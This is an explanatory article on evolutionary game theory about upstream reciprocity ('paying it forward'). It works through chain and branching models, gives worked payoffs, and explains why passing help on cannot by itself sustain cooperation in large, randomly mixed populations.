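# Upstream Tit-for-Tat and Chains of Altruism: Can Passing Help On Sustain Cooperation by Itself?

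## The helping game and the kinds of reciprocity

Upstream reciprocity means helping one person because a different person helped you. Ann helps Ben, and Ben, who is grateful or just in a better mood, helps Cara. If Cara then helps someone else, Ann's act has started a chain of help that can pass through a whole population. Most people know the idea as "paying it forward". Evolutionary game theorists, who work out mathematically which behaviours spread and which die out, have studied it since the 1980s. They want to know why people, and some animals, go to trouble for strangers they may never meet again.

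Benjamin Franklin described a clear case in a letter of 22 April 1784. He sent a man in distress ten louis d'or (French gold coins) and called the money a loan but didn't want it back. Instead, once the man could afford it, he was to lend the same sum to another honest man in similar trouble, on the same terms. Franklin hoped the money would go through many hands "before it meets with a Knave that will stop its Progress".

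Franklin is ten louis d'or poorer and content with that, since he wanted to do a lot of good with a little money. It is harder to explain why the borrower would pass the money on. Franklin won't ask for it back, and the next man in distress can't make the borrower hand it over. The borrower is better off keeping it, and so is everyone after him. So in a population where people copy whoever is doing well, you would expect the knaves who keep the money to take over.

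### The donation game

Theorists simplify such cases to the donation game, also called the giving game. One player can give another a benefit b at a cost c to itself, where b is larger than c. Both are measured in fitness, meaning the number of offspring or, if behaviour spreads by learning, the number of imitators. In one example, b = 3 and c = 1, and Ann and Ben decide at the same time whether to help each other.

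| | Ben helps | Ben refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ann helps | Ann 2, Ben 2 | Ann −1, Ben 3 |
| Ann refuses | Ann 3, Ben −1 | Ann 0, Ben 0 |

Ann earns one point more by refusing, whatever Ben does: 3 instead of 2 if he helps, and 0 instead of −1 if he doesn't. The same is true for Ben, so both refuse and get nothing, though each would have had 2 if both had helped. Sigmund (2015) notes in *The basis of morality* that this is the simplest version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The same logic holds in bigger groups. In *Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence in N-player giving games* (Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues, 2025), each helper's benefit is split equally among the other members of the group, and a player still saves c by refusing, however many of the others help.

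By the same arithmetic, helpers earn less than non-helpers in a population. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, compares cooperators, who always help, with defectors, who never do, in a well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If i of the N members are cooperators, a cooperator earns b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c on average and a defector earns bi/(N − 1). With 51 cooperators among 101 people, a cooperator earns 0.5 and a defector 1.53. The gap is slightly more than c because a cooperator can't meet himself, which leaves him one fewer cooperator to meet than a defector has. The gap approaches c as the population grows.

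Defectors therefore spread, and everyone's payoff falls as they do. The average payoff is 2 when everyone helps and 0 when nobody does. Helpers can spread instead only if they receive more help than defectors, and the extra help is worth more than the cost of helping.

### Who pays the helper back

Reciprocity is one candidate. It comes in three kinds, and they differ in who repays whom and in what a player has to know.

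Direct reciprocity means helping someone because they helped you. Ann helped Ben last week, so when Ben can help either Ann or Cara today, he picks Ann. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, in which a player helps in the first round and then does whatever the partner did in the previous round. For this to work, Ben has to recognise Ann, remember how she treated him, and keep meeting her. In Nowak's analysis, direct reciprocity can support cooperation only if the chance that the same two players meet again is greater than c/b, which is one third when b = 3 and c = 1.

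In downstream reciprocity, people help those who are known to have helped others. Ann helps Ben, Cara sees it or hears about it, and Cara later helps Ann. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, showed that natural selection can favour this even if no two individuals meet twice. Cara needs to know how Ann has treated other people, and since nobody can watch everyone, she mostly has to rely on gossip. In Sigmund's simple version, the chance of knowing a partner's record must again exceed c/b. If it does, defectors soon get a bad reputation and receive too little help to prosper.

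Franklin had upstream reciprocity in mind, where Ann helps Ben and Ben then helps Cara. Sigmund's everyday example is someone who has just had a door held open and holds the next one for whoever is behind. Ben needs to know nothing about Cara, and he needs to remember only that his last encounter went well, not who helped him. Under upstream tit-for-tat, the strict form of the rule, a player helps the first time and after that helps the next player only if somebody helped them in the previous round.

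The three rules can lead to different decisions in the same situation, as Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024) point out in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*. Suppose Ben has always been good to Ann but treats other people badly. If Ann is a direct reciprocator, she helps him. If she goes by reputation, she refuses. If she is an upstream reciprocator, she ignores Ben's past behavior and acts on how Cara treated her this morning.

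That makes the upstream rule very easy to follow, but it is also the rule's weakness. Direct and downstream reciprocators direct their help to people who have helped, while Ben helps whoever comes next, who may just as well be a defector. Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity*, give this as the reason upstream reciprocators are so open to exploitation. Ann gets something back only if the chain happens to reach her.

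Helpers can also do well with no memory at all if they live next to each other. This is network reciprocity, or spatial reciprocity when the network is a map. In a simple example, players stand on a ring and each helps both neighbours or neither, with the helpers in one block and the defectors in another. A helper well inside the block gives up 2, receives 6 and earns 4. At the border, the last helper earns only 1, while the first defector earns 3. But when a player dies, its two neighbours compete to fill the place, and the higher earner is more likely to succeed. If the last helper dies, a helper earning 4 competes with a defector earning 3. If the first defector dies, a helper earning 1 competes with a defector earning 0. The helper has the advantage both times, so the block tends to grow. Nowak's general rule is that b/c must exceed the average number of neighbours. Here b/c is 3 and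 each player has two neighbours, so the condition is met. If everyone had four neighbours, the same b and c would not be enough.

### Two tests of success

"Cooperation can survive" may mean two different things in this literature, and some of the apparent disagreements between models come from mixing them up.

A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by switching to another one while all the others stick to it. In the one-off donation game, "always refuse" is a Nash equilibrium because a lone player who starts to help lowers their payoff from 0 to −1. "Always help" is not, because a lone player who stops helping raises their payoff from 2 to 3.

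The other test is about which type multiplies. Each type earns some average payoff, and types that earn more than the population average become more common, whether by having more offspring or by attracting more imitators. Nobody has to reason about anything. The usual mathematical form is the replicator equation. If a fraction x of a large population plays one strategy and the rest play another, then

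dx/dt = x(1 − x)(F − G),

where F is the average payoff of the first strategy and G that of the second. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when either type is rare. The sign of F − G decides the direction.

Evolutionary stability belongs with this second test. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, a few newcomers with another strategy earn less and die out. Stability concerns whether cooperation can last once it exists, not how it started. For example, if b is still 3 and c is still 1, and each pair has a one-half chance of meeting again after every round, pairs play two rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players then earn 4 each. A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player earns 3 from the first round and nothing afterwards, while the tit-for-tat player loses 1. Two defectors earn 0. A lone defector among tit-for-tat players earns less than they do (3 against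 4), and a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors also earns less than they do (−1 against 0), so both strategies are stable. With random pairing, tit-for-tat spreads if more than half the population already plays it and disappears if less than half does.

Dubey and Chakraborty apply the replicator equation to a deliberately simple model of upstream reciprocity, in which a fixed fraction h of the upstream reciprocators feel grateful enough to help at any moment. If reciprocators make up a share x of a well-mixed population and the rest are defectors, both types receive hbx on average, but only the reciprocators lose hc by helping. So F − G is −hc whatever x is, and the reciprocators decline from any starting point, though rare mutations keep a few in the population. This result depends heavily on holding h fixed. Real gratitude should depend on how much help is going round, and with h fixed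 these players are in effect helping at random some of the time. The model still shows the basic problem, that defectors receive as much help as reciprocators without giving any.

A strategy can pass the first test and still do badly when strategies compete. Pal and colleagues studied a finite population whose members meet repeatedly in random pairs. Full cooperation by upstream reciprocity alone can be a Nash equilibrium there, but the chance that a given pair will meet again must exceed c/b, as it must for direct reciprocity. When they simulated 50 players who learned by imitation and could use only upstream reciprocity, with b = 5 and c = 1, the strategies that lasted were almost always ones that refused to help.

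Part of the explanation is probably that the cooperative equilibrium is so narrow. Players in this model can be forgiving, meaning they sometimes help even after a refusal. In an endless game with the same numbers, direct reciprocators can forgive up to 80 per cent of refusals before the equilibrium breaks down, according to the formulas of Pal and colleagues. For upstream reciprocators the limit is about 7.5 per cent, and it shrinks as the population grows. So even when a cooperative equilibrium exists, a population of imitators may be unlikely to reach it or stay there.

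### Where the idea and its names came from

The biologist Richard Alexander defined indirect reciprocity in 1979 and made it a central idea in his 1987 book *The Biology of Moral Systems*. He wrote that in direct reciprocity the helper expects a return from the person who received the help, while in indirect reciprocity the helper expects it from someone else, possibly society at large. He claimed that moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity. According to Sigmund, Alexander gave two examples of how the return might come about. In one, A helps B, B helps C, and C helps A. In the other, C sees A help B and later helps A, who then helps C.

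Those two examples grew into separate literatures. In 1989, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modeled the cycle as a closed loop of players who pass help along. They found it fragile, because help has to travel so far before it returns that the cycle easily breaks. The example with the onlooker led to a large body of theory on reputation, following Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 model, which removed the need for A and C ever to meet again. Upstream reciprocity got comparatively little attention, though Martin Nowak and Sébastien Roch returned to it in 2007 with a model that treats a chain of help as a random walk through the population.

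The terms "upstream" and "downstream" are easiest to understand if you picture help flowing from A to B to C. An upstream reciprocator looks upstream, at what has just reached him, while a downstream reciprocator looks downstream, at what the person in front of him passes on to others. Dubey and Chakraborty repeat the usual back-scratching versions. Upstream reciprocity is "You scratch my back and I'll scratch someone else's", and in downstream reciprocity I scratch your back and someone else scratches mine.

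Upstream reciprocity is also called upstream indirect reciprocity, generalized reciprocity, pay-it-forward reciprocity, serial reciprocity and "misguided reciprocity". Upstream tit-for-tat also appears as A-TFT, short for alternating tit-for-tat. "Generalized reciprocity" usually means the upstream kind, especially in work on animals, but Sasaki and colleagues also use it for any system in which the return comes from a third party. "Indirect reciprocity" on its own now tends to mean only the kind based on reputation. Nowak's well-known rule for indirect reciprocity, for instance, concerns how often people know each other's reputations, and it gives no support to a chain like Franklin's.

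## How one act of help starts a chain

In Martin Nowak and Sébastien Roch's 2007 model, help passes from one person to the next, like Franklin's loan. Each player has two probabilities. The starting probability q is the chance that a player helps somebody unprompted. The passing probability p is the chance that a player who has just received help then helps someone else. Because p applies only after a player receives help, players who receive little also pass little on. In Dubey and Chakraborty's model, by contrast, the level of gratitude is fixed.

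### One chain, step by step

In *Upstream reciprocity in heterogeneous networks* (Iwagami and Masuda, 2009), every player gets one turn per time step to start a chain, so a population of 10,000 can produce up to 10,000 chains per step. On her turn, Ann does nothing with probability 1 − q, and the chain is empty. With probability q she helps a random person, Ben, and she loses c while he gains b. Ben then passes help on with probability p, losing c so that a random person of his own gains b. The chain continues until someone who receives help doesn't pass it on.

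Suppose again that b = 3 and c = 1, and that the chain runs from Ann to Ben to Cara to Dan, who stops it like the knave in Franklin's letter. Ann ends with −1, Ben and Cara with 2 each, and Dan with 3, the most of the four. Together they gain 6, which is b − c for each of the three acts.

Mathematically, the chain is a random walk that ends at a random moment and can visit the same player more than once. If it comes back to Ben, he receives another b and decides again with the same p, regardless of who helped him, how often he has already given, or his position in the chain. Real people are surely less consistent, and someone who has already passed on several favours may feel that he has done enough. But a constant p makes the chain easy to calculate.

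### Four types of player

Since p and q lie between 0 and 1, every strategy is a point in a square. Nowak and Roch concentrate on the corners. A defector (p = 0, q = 0) neither starts chains nor passes help on. A spontaneous helper (p = 0, q = 1) starts a chain at every turn but never passes on help it receives. Nowak and Roch call this player a "classical cooperator" because it gives regardless of experience, like the cooperators in simpler models. A passer-on has q = 0 and a high p, and a generous helper has q = 1 and a high p.

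The last two types, passers-on and generous helpers, can't be placed exactly at their corners, because with p = 1 a chain among them would never end. Iwagami and Masuda therefore set p at 0.8 for both. They call the choice arbitrary and repeat some of their simulations with 0.7 and 0.9. These small changes in p make a large difference to how long a chain lasts.

### How long a chain lasts

Suppose everyone has the same p and Ann has just started a chain. The first act has happened. A second follows with probability p, a third with probability p², a fourth with probability p³, and so on. The mean number of acts is the sum of these probabilities:

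1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p).

The chance of exactly k acts is p^(k−1)(1 − p), because k − 1 recipients must pass help on and the next must not. This is the geometric distribution, which also describes how many rolls of a die it takes to get a six.

The mean chain length is 2 acts at p = 0.5, 5 at p = 0.8 and 10 at p = 0.9. Most chains are shorter than the mean, because a few long ones raise it. At p = 0.8, one chain in five ends after a single act and almost half end within three. About one in nine lasts more than ten.

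News reports tend to pick out very long chains. *The Social Contagion of Generosity*, a 2014 paper by Milena Tsvetkova and Michael Macy, opens with a drive-through in Winnipeg where, one December morning in 2012, a stranger paid for the next customer's coffee. More than 226 customers in a row then did the same. The chance of such a run would have been less than one in a billion trillion if each customer had passed the favour on with probability 0.8, and about one in ten if the probability had been 0.99. So these customers were probably far more willing to pass help on than the players in the simulations.

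That may be because passing it on cost them so little. A customer who gets a free coffee and buys the next one has spent about what she came to spend. Because the benefit and the cost are nearly equal, a drive-through chain can be very long and create almost no surplus. The first customer pays for an extra order, whoever stops the chain gets a free one, and everyone between them ends up roughly even. We also hear only about the chains that somebody thought worth reporting. *Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity* (Horita, Takezawa and colleagues, 2016) describes the cooperation in a laboratory test with large groups as short-lived.

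### Cooperativity

The length of a chain only matters if somebody starts one. Nowak and Roch combine the two in a single measure, the cooperativity s, which is the expected number of helping acts that one player sets off per time step. A player starts a chain with probability q, and the chain then has 1/(1 − p) acts on average, so

s = q/(1 − p).

You can get the same result by following one average player instead of one chain. If everyone behaves alike, each player gives and receives an average of s acts of help per time step. Each player starts q of the acts they give and performs the other ps in response to help received. So s = q + ps, which gives s = q/(1 − p), as before. Each player earns s(b − c) per time step. With b = 3 and c = 1, generous helpers with p = 0.8 have s = 5 and earn 10 each in a population of their own kind, while spontaneous helpers have s = 1 and earn 2 each in theirs.

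Passers-on continue a chain of help but never start one, so in a population made up only of them, everyone scores zero, the same as defectors.

Help rises in proportion to q, since twice as many chains produce twice as many acts. Raising p has a larger effect when p is already high. Going from 0 to 0.1 adds about 0.11 acts per chain, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 5. The increase from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the share of recipients who stop from one in five to one in ten, and halving that share doubles the length of the chain from any starting point. The increase from 0 to 0.1 cuts the share by only a tenth.

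A population can therefore produce a lot of help with few spontaneous good deeds. If players start a chain at one turn in ten and pass help on nine times in ten, s is 1, which is as much help as if everyone started a chain at every turn and nobody passed help on.

### Defectors in the mix

So far everyone has had the same p. Now let a fraction x of a large, well-mixed population be generous helpers and the rest defectors. A generous helper starts a chain. The next person is another helper with probability x, and that helper passes help on with probability p. Each further link therefore happens with probability xp, and the mean length falls to

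1/(1 − xp).

With p = 0.8 and half the population defecting, the average chain length is 1/0.6, or about 1.7 acts, down from 5 with no defectors. The number of people starting chains also halves, so the average player receives 0.83 acts per time step instead of 5. Replacing half the helpers with defectors therefore removes five sixths of the help.

Other replacements reduce helping less. If the other half are spontaneous helpers, everyone starts chains but most chains still break early, and the average is 1.67 acts per player. If the other half are passers-on, only half the players start chains but each chain runs to its full length of 5, and the average is 2.5. At these values, willingness to pass help on adds more helping than willingness to start chains.

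Chains of help are usually short, contrary to the popular idea that one kind act spreads far and wide. In the half-and-half population, 60 per cent of chains end with the first recipient, and only about one in a hundred gets past five acts. Even if helpers passed on every favour, the mean length would only be 2, because half of all recipients would still be defectors. With p = 1 the mean is 1/(1 − x), so if one member in ten is a defector, chains can't average more than ten acts, however willing the others are to help. The average chain is just as short in a population of ten million as in one of ten thousand.

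### Chains that branch

A chain in which each recipient helps at most one other person can last, but it can't grow. Nowak and Roch suggest a variant in which a recipient helps several people. Catherine Ryan Hyde's 1999 novel *Pay It Forward* uses the same idea: a twelve-year-old boy draws up a plan in which everyone who receives a big favour does one for each of three other people.

Mathematicians call this a branching process. They first studied such processes to find out whether family names would die out when each man passes his name to a random number of sons. Here the "children" of a recipient are the people she goes on to help. If she helps k people with probability p and otherwise nobody, each act of help leads to m = kp further acts on average.

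Lecture notes from Durham University give the condition for growth. If m is 1 or less, and there is some chance that a recipient helps nobody, the process is certain to die out. If m is greater than 1, it has some chance of going on for ever. When m is below 1, the average total is 1/(1 − m) acts, including the first. In the plain chain, k is 1 and m equals p, so the average is 1/(1 − p), as before. A plain chain can't grow, because p can't exceed 1.

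With three recipients each and p = 0.8, m is 2.4. The tenth round after the first recipient would then contain about 6,300 acts on average. Success still isn't certain, because the first few people may all let the favour drop. Call the chance of dying out ρ. The process dies if the first recipient helps nobody, or if she helps k people and everything that follows from each of them dies out too. So

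ρ = (1 − p) + pρ^k,

and the smallest positive solution is the right one. For k = 3 and p = 0.8 it is about 0.21. Roughly four first favours in five would set off something that keeps growing.

Defectors lower m to kpx. If half the population defects, p is 0.8 and each willing recipient helps two others, m is 0.8. The process then dies out, but after an average of 5 acts instead of the plain chain's 1.7. If each helps three others, m is 1.2 and the process can grow, though it still dies out after about 82 per cent of first favours. Growth is possible only if helpers make up more than 1/(kp) of the population, which is about 42 per cent when k = 3. Branching can therefore let one act spread widely even if many people never pass help on.

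But helping more people requires much more of each recipient. A recipient who helps three others gives up 3c and receives only one b. If b = 3 and c = 1, she gains nothing overall, and helping four would leave her worse off than if she had never been helped. So p would probably fall as k rises, which works against growth. The formula also assumes an endless supply of new people who can respond. In a real town, recipients would soon be getting favours from several people at once, and they would run out of money or time to pass them on.

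### How much help, and for whom

Longer chains and branching both raise the amount of help in a population, but they don't change who gets it, because helpers still pick recipients at random.

In *Participation costs can suppress the evolution of upstream reciprocity*, Peña, Pestelacci and colleagues (2011) separate the two by counting how often each type receives help and how often it gives help. In a well-mixed population, all types receive help equally often, and the type with the higher cooperativity gives it more often. In the half-and-half population with p = 0.8, everyone receives 0.83 acts of help per time step, worth 2.5 points. Defectors keep all 2.5 points. Generous helpers start one chain each and pass on 0.8 of the help they receive. They lose 1.67 points by giving this help and are left with 0.83.

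If the helpers pass on every favour, everyone gets more help. Generous helpers earn 1 point instead of 0.83, but defectors earn 3 instead of 2.5, so the gap widens from 1.67 to 2. Ann can't count on her good deed coming back to her either. Even in a population of 10,000 generous helpers, only about one chain in 2,500 returns to the person who started it.

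## Why chains fail in a large, randomly mixed population

Nowak and Roch concluded in 2007 that upstream reciprocity alone does not lead to the evolution of cooperation. In a large, randomly mixed population, a helper receives no more help than a defector, and only the helper gives anything up by helping. This holds for every mix of types and any values of b and c, and the proof takes a few lines of algebra.

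### Everyone receives the same amount

In a population so large that no single player noticeably affects the total amount of help, random passing gives every type of player the same expected number of helping acts per time step, H.

A player of type i starts a chain with probability qᵢ and passes on a share pᵢ of the H acts she receives. In total she gives qᵢ + pᵢH acts, and she earns

bH − c(qᵢ + pᵢH).

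H follows in the same way as cooperativity did. If q̄ and p̄ are the population averages of q and p, then H = q̄ + p̄H, and

H = q̄/(1 − p̄).

However, H can be much lower than the average cooperativity. If half the population are generous helpers with s = 5 and half are defectors with s = 0, the average cooperativity is 2.5, but H is only 0.83 because many chains break early.

H is also only an expectation. In that half-and-half population, about 43 per cent of players receive nothing in a given time step, and a lucky helper can earn more than an unlucky defector. But luck doesn't depend on type, and in a very large population it averages out.

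### Who gives more

When you subtract one type's payoff from another's, bH cancels. Type 1 earns more than type 2 by

−c[(q₁ − q₂) + (p₁ − p₂)H],

which is just the difference in what the two types spend on helping. Defectors spend nothing, so nobody can earn more than they do, and any type that gives help earns less.

It takes one more step to compare two types that both help. The difference between what a type gives and what it receives is

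qᵢ + pᵢH − H = (1 − pᵢ)(sᵢ − H).

So a type gives more than it receives if its cooperativity is above H, and less if it is below H. The population as a whole gives exactly as much as it receives, so if there are only two types, one must be above H and the other below it. The type with the lower cooperativity gives less and earns more, whatever the mix.

Peña and colleagues get the same result by following the random walk from player to player and counting how often it enters and leaves each type. When recipients are random, their formula for the gap reduces to

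−c[q₁(1 − p₂) − q₂(1 − p₁)]/(1 − p̄).

The square bracket is positive whenever type 1 has the higher cooperativity. The shares of the two types affect the payoff gap only through p̄, which changes its size but never its sign. No mixture therefore gives the two types equal payoffs, so they cannot stably coexist, and the less cooperative type takes over completely.

With three or more types, higher cooperativity no longer always means a lower payoff. Suppose 80 per cent of the population are defectors, 10 per cent are spontaneous helpers, and 10 per cent start a chain at every second turn and pass help on with probability 0.8. The last group has a cooperativity of 2.5, against 1 for the spontaneous helpers. But its members receive so little help that they rarely have any to pass on, and they give 0.63 acts per time step while the spontaneous helpers give 1. With b = 3 and c = 1, the defectors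 still do best, gaining 0.49 points, while the last group loses 0.14 and the spontaneous helpers lose 0.51.

Under the replicator equation, the final population can also include people who are willing to pass help on but never receive any. People who start chains always do worse than the defectors and eventually disappear. Passers-on do worse only while there is help to pass on. Once the starters have gone, passers-on earn zero like everyone else, so some of them can survive.

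### The gap in numbers

In the table, generous helpers have p = 0.8, everyone else is a defector, b is 3 and c is 1.

| Share of generous helpers | Acts each player receives (H) | A generous helper earns | A defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −1 (a lone helper) | 0 |
| 10% | 0.11 | −0.76 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 3.21 | 6.07 | 9.64 |
| 100% | 5 | 10 | 15 (a lone defector) |

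Everyone earns more as you go down the table, but in every row the defector earns more than the helper. A lone defector among generous helpers receives 5 acts of help worth 15 points, just as they do, but keeps the 5 points that each of them gives up by helping. A lone helper among defectors starts a chain at every turn, but each chain stops at once, and the helper ends up with fewer points than everyone else.

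Universal generosity is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, because a player gains 5 points by defecting. It is not evolutionarily stable either, because a few defectors in a generous population earn more and multiply. Universal defection meets both conditions when the alternative is generous helping.

The gap is also widest where helpers are most common. If a share x of the population are generous helpers, it equals

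c/(1 − xp),

which is c times the average length of a chain. So the more successful the chains are, the larger the defectors' advantage. Under the replicator equation, generous helpers with p = 0.8 fall from 99 per cent of the population to 1 per cent in only 60 per cent of the time that spontaneous helpers take. Passing help on makes a cooperative population richer while it lasts, and it also makes it collapse sooner.

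### Helping only after being helped

Generous helpers may be too trusting, since they start new chains whatever happens to them. Players using upstream tit-for-tat are more cautious and stop helping after a refusal. Rankin and Taborsky (2009), in *Assortment and the Evolution of Generalized Reciprocity*, studied these players in an infinite population where everyone meets a new stranger in each round.

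Suppose 90 per cent of the population play upstream tit-for-tat and the rest are defectors. In the first round, 90 per cent of players help. In the second, the reciprocators who met a defector refuse to help, and the share who help drops to 81 per cent. The share keeps falling by a tenth of its value each round, to 48 per cent in round seven and 12 per cent in round twenty. Cooperation dies away within the players' lifetimes, before selection has had time to change the mix of strategies.

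With b = 3 and c = 1, defectors earn 2.7 in the first round and reciprocators 1.7, and in round twenty they earn 0.36 and 0.23. The gap narrows because reciprocators help less and less often, but defectors stay ahead in every round. Reciprocators direct both favours and refusals at the next person they meet, not at the person who earned them. After meeting a defector, a reciprocator therefore refuses to help someone who is probably another reciprocator, and the defector goes unpunished.

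Rankin and Taborsky find that no choice of payoffs makes upstream reciprocators stable against both defectors and unconditional cooperators while encounters are random. This includes the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and both get home if either of them digs. Each driver does better to dig if the other won't. Rand and Nowak, in *Human cooperation*, point out that cooperators and defectors can coexist in this game even in a well-mixed population, but upstream reciprocity isn't what sustains the cooperation. Rankin and Taborsky prove that to invade a population of defectors and then keep defectors out, reciprocators must help in the first round with a probability below a certain threshold. To do the same against unconditional cooperators, they need a probability above that threshold.

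### Trying to rescue the chain

Making chains longer increases the reward for defecting. If everyone is generous and p rises from 0.8 to 0.9, each player receives 10 acts instead of 5 and earns 20 points instead of 10. But a lone defector earns 30 instead of 15, so the reward for defecting doubles from 5 points to 10.

Branching has the same drawback. Suppose half the population are defectors, and each generous helper who passes help on does so for two people instead of one. H rises from 0.83 to 2.5. Helpers' earnings also rise from 0.83 to 2.5 points, but defectors' earnings rise from 2.5 to 7.5. As long as recipients are random, defectors get their full share of the help, however many people each helper reaches.

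Raising the benefit b does not close the gap between helpers and defectors, because the gap does not depend on b. If b is 30 instead of 3, generous helpers in a population of their own kind earn 145 each and a lone defector earns 150, so the gap is still 5. Direct reciprocity, reputation and networks, by contrast, all work if b is large enough compared with c. A higher b does make the relative difference much smaller. If people copy others based on relative earnings, defection will therefore spread more slowly and chance will play a larger part, but helpers will still have no advantage.

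Dubey and Chakraborty give a formula for the share of upstream reciprocators that mutation maintains among defectors, and it doesn't include b either. With c = 1, a mutation rate of 0.01 and half the reciprocators feeling grateful at any time, the share is about 2 per cent, whether b is 3 or 300. Pal and colleagues found a similar result when they simulated finite populations. They varied the ratio of benefit to cost, the population size and the strength of selection, and upstream reciprocity alone did not stabilise cooperation in any of these runs.

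Everyone gains if everyone passes help on, which is the moral argument for doing it, but each player decides only for herself. Suppose Ann lives among 9,999 other generous helpers and stops helping. She saves 5 points per time step. The 5 acts she no longer gives would have led to 20 more, so 25 acts disappear, and the others together lose about 55 points. Because this loss is spread across the whole population, each of the others loses only about 0.005 points. Ann loses about the same amount, so she is still better off by almost the full 5 points.

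The common good could matter more if whole towns competed with one another. A town of helpers would be richer than a town of defectors and might grow faster or attract more imitators. Rand and Nowak call this multilevel selection, and it can favour cooperators even while defectors do better inside each town. But it requires competition between groups, and a well-mixed population has no groups.

### What the proof assumes

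Rand and Nowak's distinction between mechanisms and behaviours explains why none of these repairs works. They define a mechanism for the evolution of cooperation as a pattern of interaction, meaning who meets whom and who competes with whom, that can make selection favour cooperators. Upstream reciprocity is something people do within such a pattern, and its own evolution needs explaining. Adding it to a Prisoner's Dilemma does not make selection favour cooperation.

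The result does not depend much on p and q being constant. Constant values give a simple formula for H, but defectors would still earn the most if people followed far more complicated rules, such as passing on only large favours, giving up after three disappointments, or helping twice as much on some days. The result depends on how recipients are chosen. If help goes to random people in a very large population, everyone has the same expected receipts, and those who give nothing have the lowest costs.

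First, the population has to be very large. In a small group, Ann's help has a fair chance of coming back to her, and so does her refusal, so what she receives depends on what she does. *Clustering in Large Networks Does Not Promote Upstream Reciprocity* (Masuda, 2011) notes that in most theories, upstream reciprocity works only if players form short cycles, which implies a small population, or if another mechanism already supports cooperation. Population size also limits how forgiving players can be in the cooperative equilibrium that Pal and colleagues found. In their endless game with b = 5 and c = 1, players can forgive at most about 7.5 per cent of refusals in a population of 50, but only 0.4 per cent in a population of 1,000.

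This result also depends on recipients being random. If helpers live next to one another, or meet other helpers more often than by chance, they receive more help than average and defectors receive less. The term bH then no longer cancels, and a large benefit can outweigh the cost of helping. Peña and colleagues point out that direct, downstream and network reciprocity all produce some sorting of this kind, while upstream reciprocity produces none.

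The proof also assumes that players don't remember their partners. If Ben sometimes returned Ann's favour to her instead of passing it on, her help would earn her something that defectors never get. With b = 3 and c = 1, a one-in-three chance of getting the favour straight back would cover the cost of giving it.

Finally, nobody has a reputation. If Ben knew that Cara had refused everyone and turned her down for it, she would get less help than Ann, and what she gained by refusing might no longer make up for the help she lost.

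## Upstream tit-for-tat around a closed loop

In Boyd and Richerson's 1989 model, N players stand in a ring and each can help only the next one, so a favour that everyone passes on must return to the player who gave it. The model tests an idea of Alexander's. He thought indirect reciprocity could sustain cooperation in very large societies, as tit-for-tat does in pairs (Richerson and Boyd, 1997, *The Evolution of Human Ultra-sociality*).

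In each round, all players decide at the same time whether to give up c so that the next player in the ring gains b. After each round, another follows with probability w. Players using upstream tit-for-tat help in the first round, and in later rounds only if the player before them helped them in the previous round. If everyone follows this rule, each player earns b − c in every round.

### One refusal goes round the ring

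Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara, Dan and Eve form a ring of five. Ann is a defector and the other four play upstream tit-for-tat.

| Round | Ann helps Ben | Ben helps Cara | Cara helps Dan | Dan helps Eve | Eve helps Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| 5 | no | no | no | no | no |

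Ann refuses to help Ben in round one, so he refuses Cara in round two. Cara refuses Dan in round three, Dan refuses Eve in round four, and Eve refuses Ann in round five. Ann's refusal has come back to her after N − 1 steps, here four, and nobody in the ring ever helps again.

With b = 3 and c = 1, Ann collects 3 points in each of the first four rounds, or 12 in all. Eve ends with 5, Dan with 3, Cara with 1 and Ben with −1. The punishment therefore falls first and hardest on Ben, who did nothing wrong, and reaches Ann last. Richerson and Boyd make the same complaint about tit-for-tat in large groups generally, where withdrawing help from a defector also ends cooperation among the cooperators.

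If Ann had helped, she would have earned 2 points a round. Defecting leaves her ahead for five rounds, level after six and behind from the seventh on.

### How long the game has to last

Whether Ann should defect thus depends on how many rounds she can expect. The game reaches a round that is t rounds away with probability w^t, so a player in a fully cooperative ring expects

(b − c)(1 + w + w² + …) = (b − c)/(1 − w).

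A lone defector receives help in the first N − 1 rounds and never pays for any, so she expects

b(1 + w + … + w^(N−2)) = b(1 − w^(N−1))/(1 − w).

Cooperating pays better if b − c is larger than b − bw^(N−1), which simplifies to

w^(N−1) > c/b.

This is Boyd and Richerson's condition, as Masuda sets it out. If it holds, a lone defector earns less than she would by cooperating, so full cooperation is stable against defectors in the Nash sense.

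The condition also follows from a single favour. Ann loses c now by helping Ben. The favour takes N − 1 more rounds to return to her, and the game lasts that long with probability w^(N−1), so her expected return is bw^(N−1).

With c/b = 1/3, the ring needs the following values:

| Players in the ring | w must exceed | Average number of rounds at that w |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 2.4 |
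| 5 | 0.76 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 8.7 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 18 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 91 |

In a ring of two, Ann and Ben each come after the other, so upstream tit-for-tat is ordinary tit-for-tat and the condition is the one for direct reciprocity, w > c/b. A ring needs at least three players for Ann to be helped by someone she didn't help.

Large rings are harder to sustain than the w column suggests, because 0.94 and 0.99 look close together. The average number of rounds is easier to interpret. At these payoffs, a ring needs an average of almost as many rounds as it has players, so with an average of ten rounds (w = 0.9) it can have at most 11 members.

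Raising the benefit b helps in a ring, unlike in a large, randomly mixed population, but not in proportion. Increasing b tenfold, from 3 to 30, only reduces the average number of rounds a ring of 100 needs from 91 to about 30.

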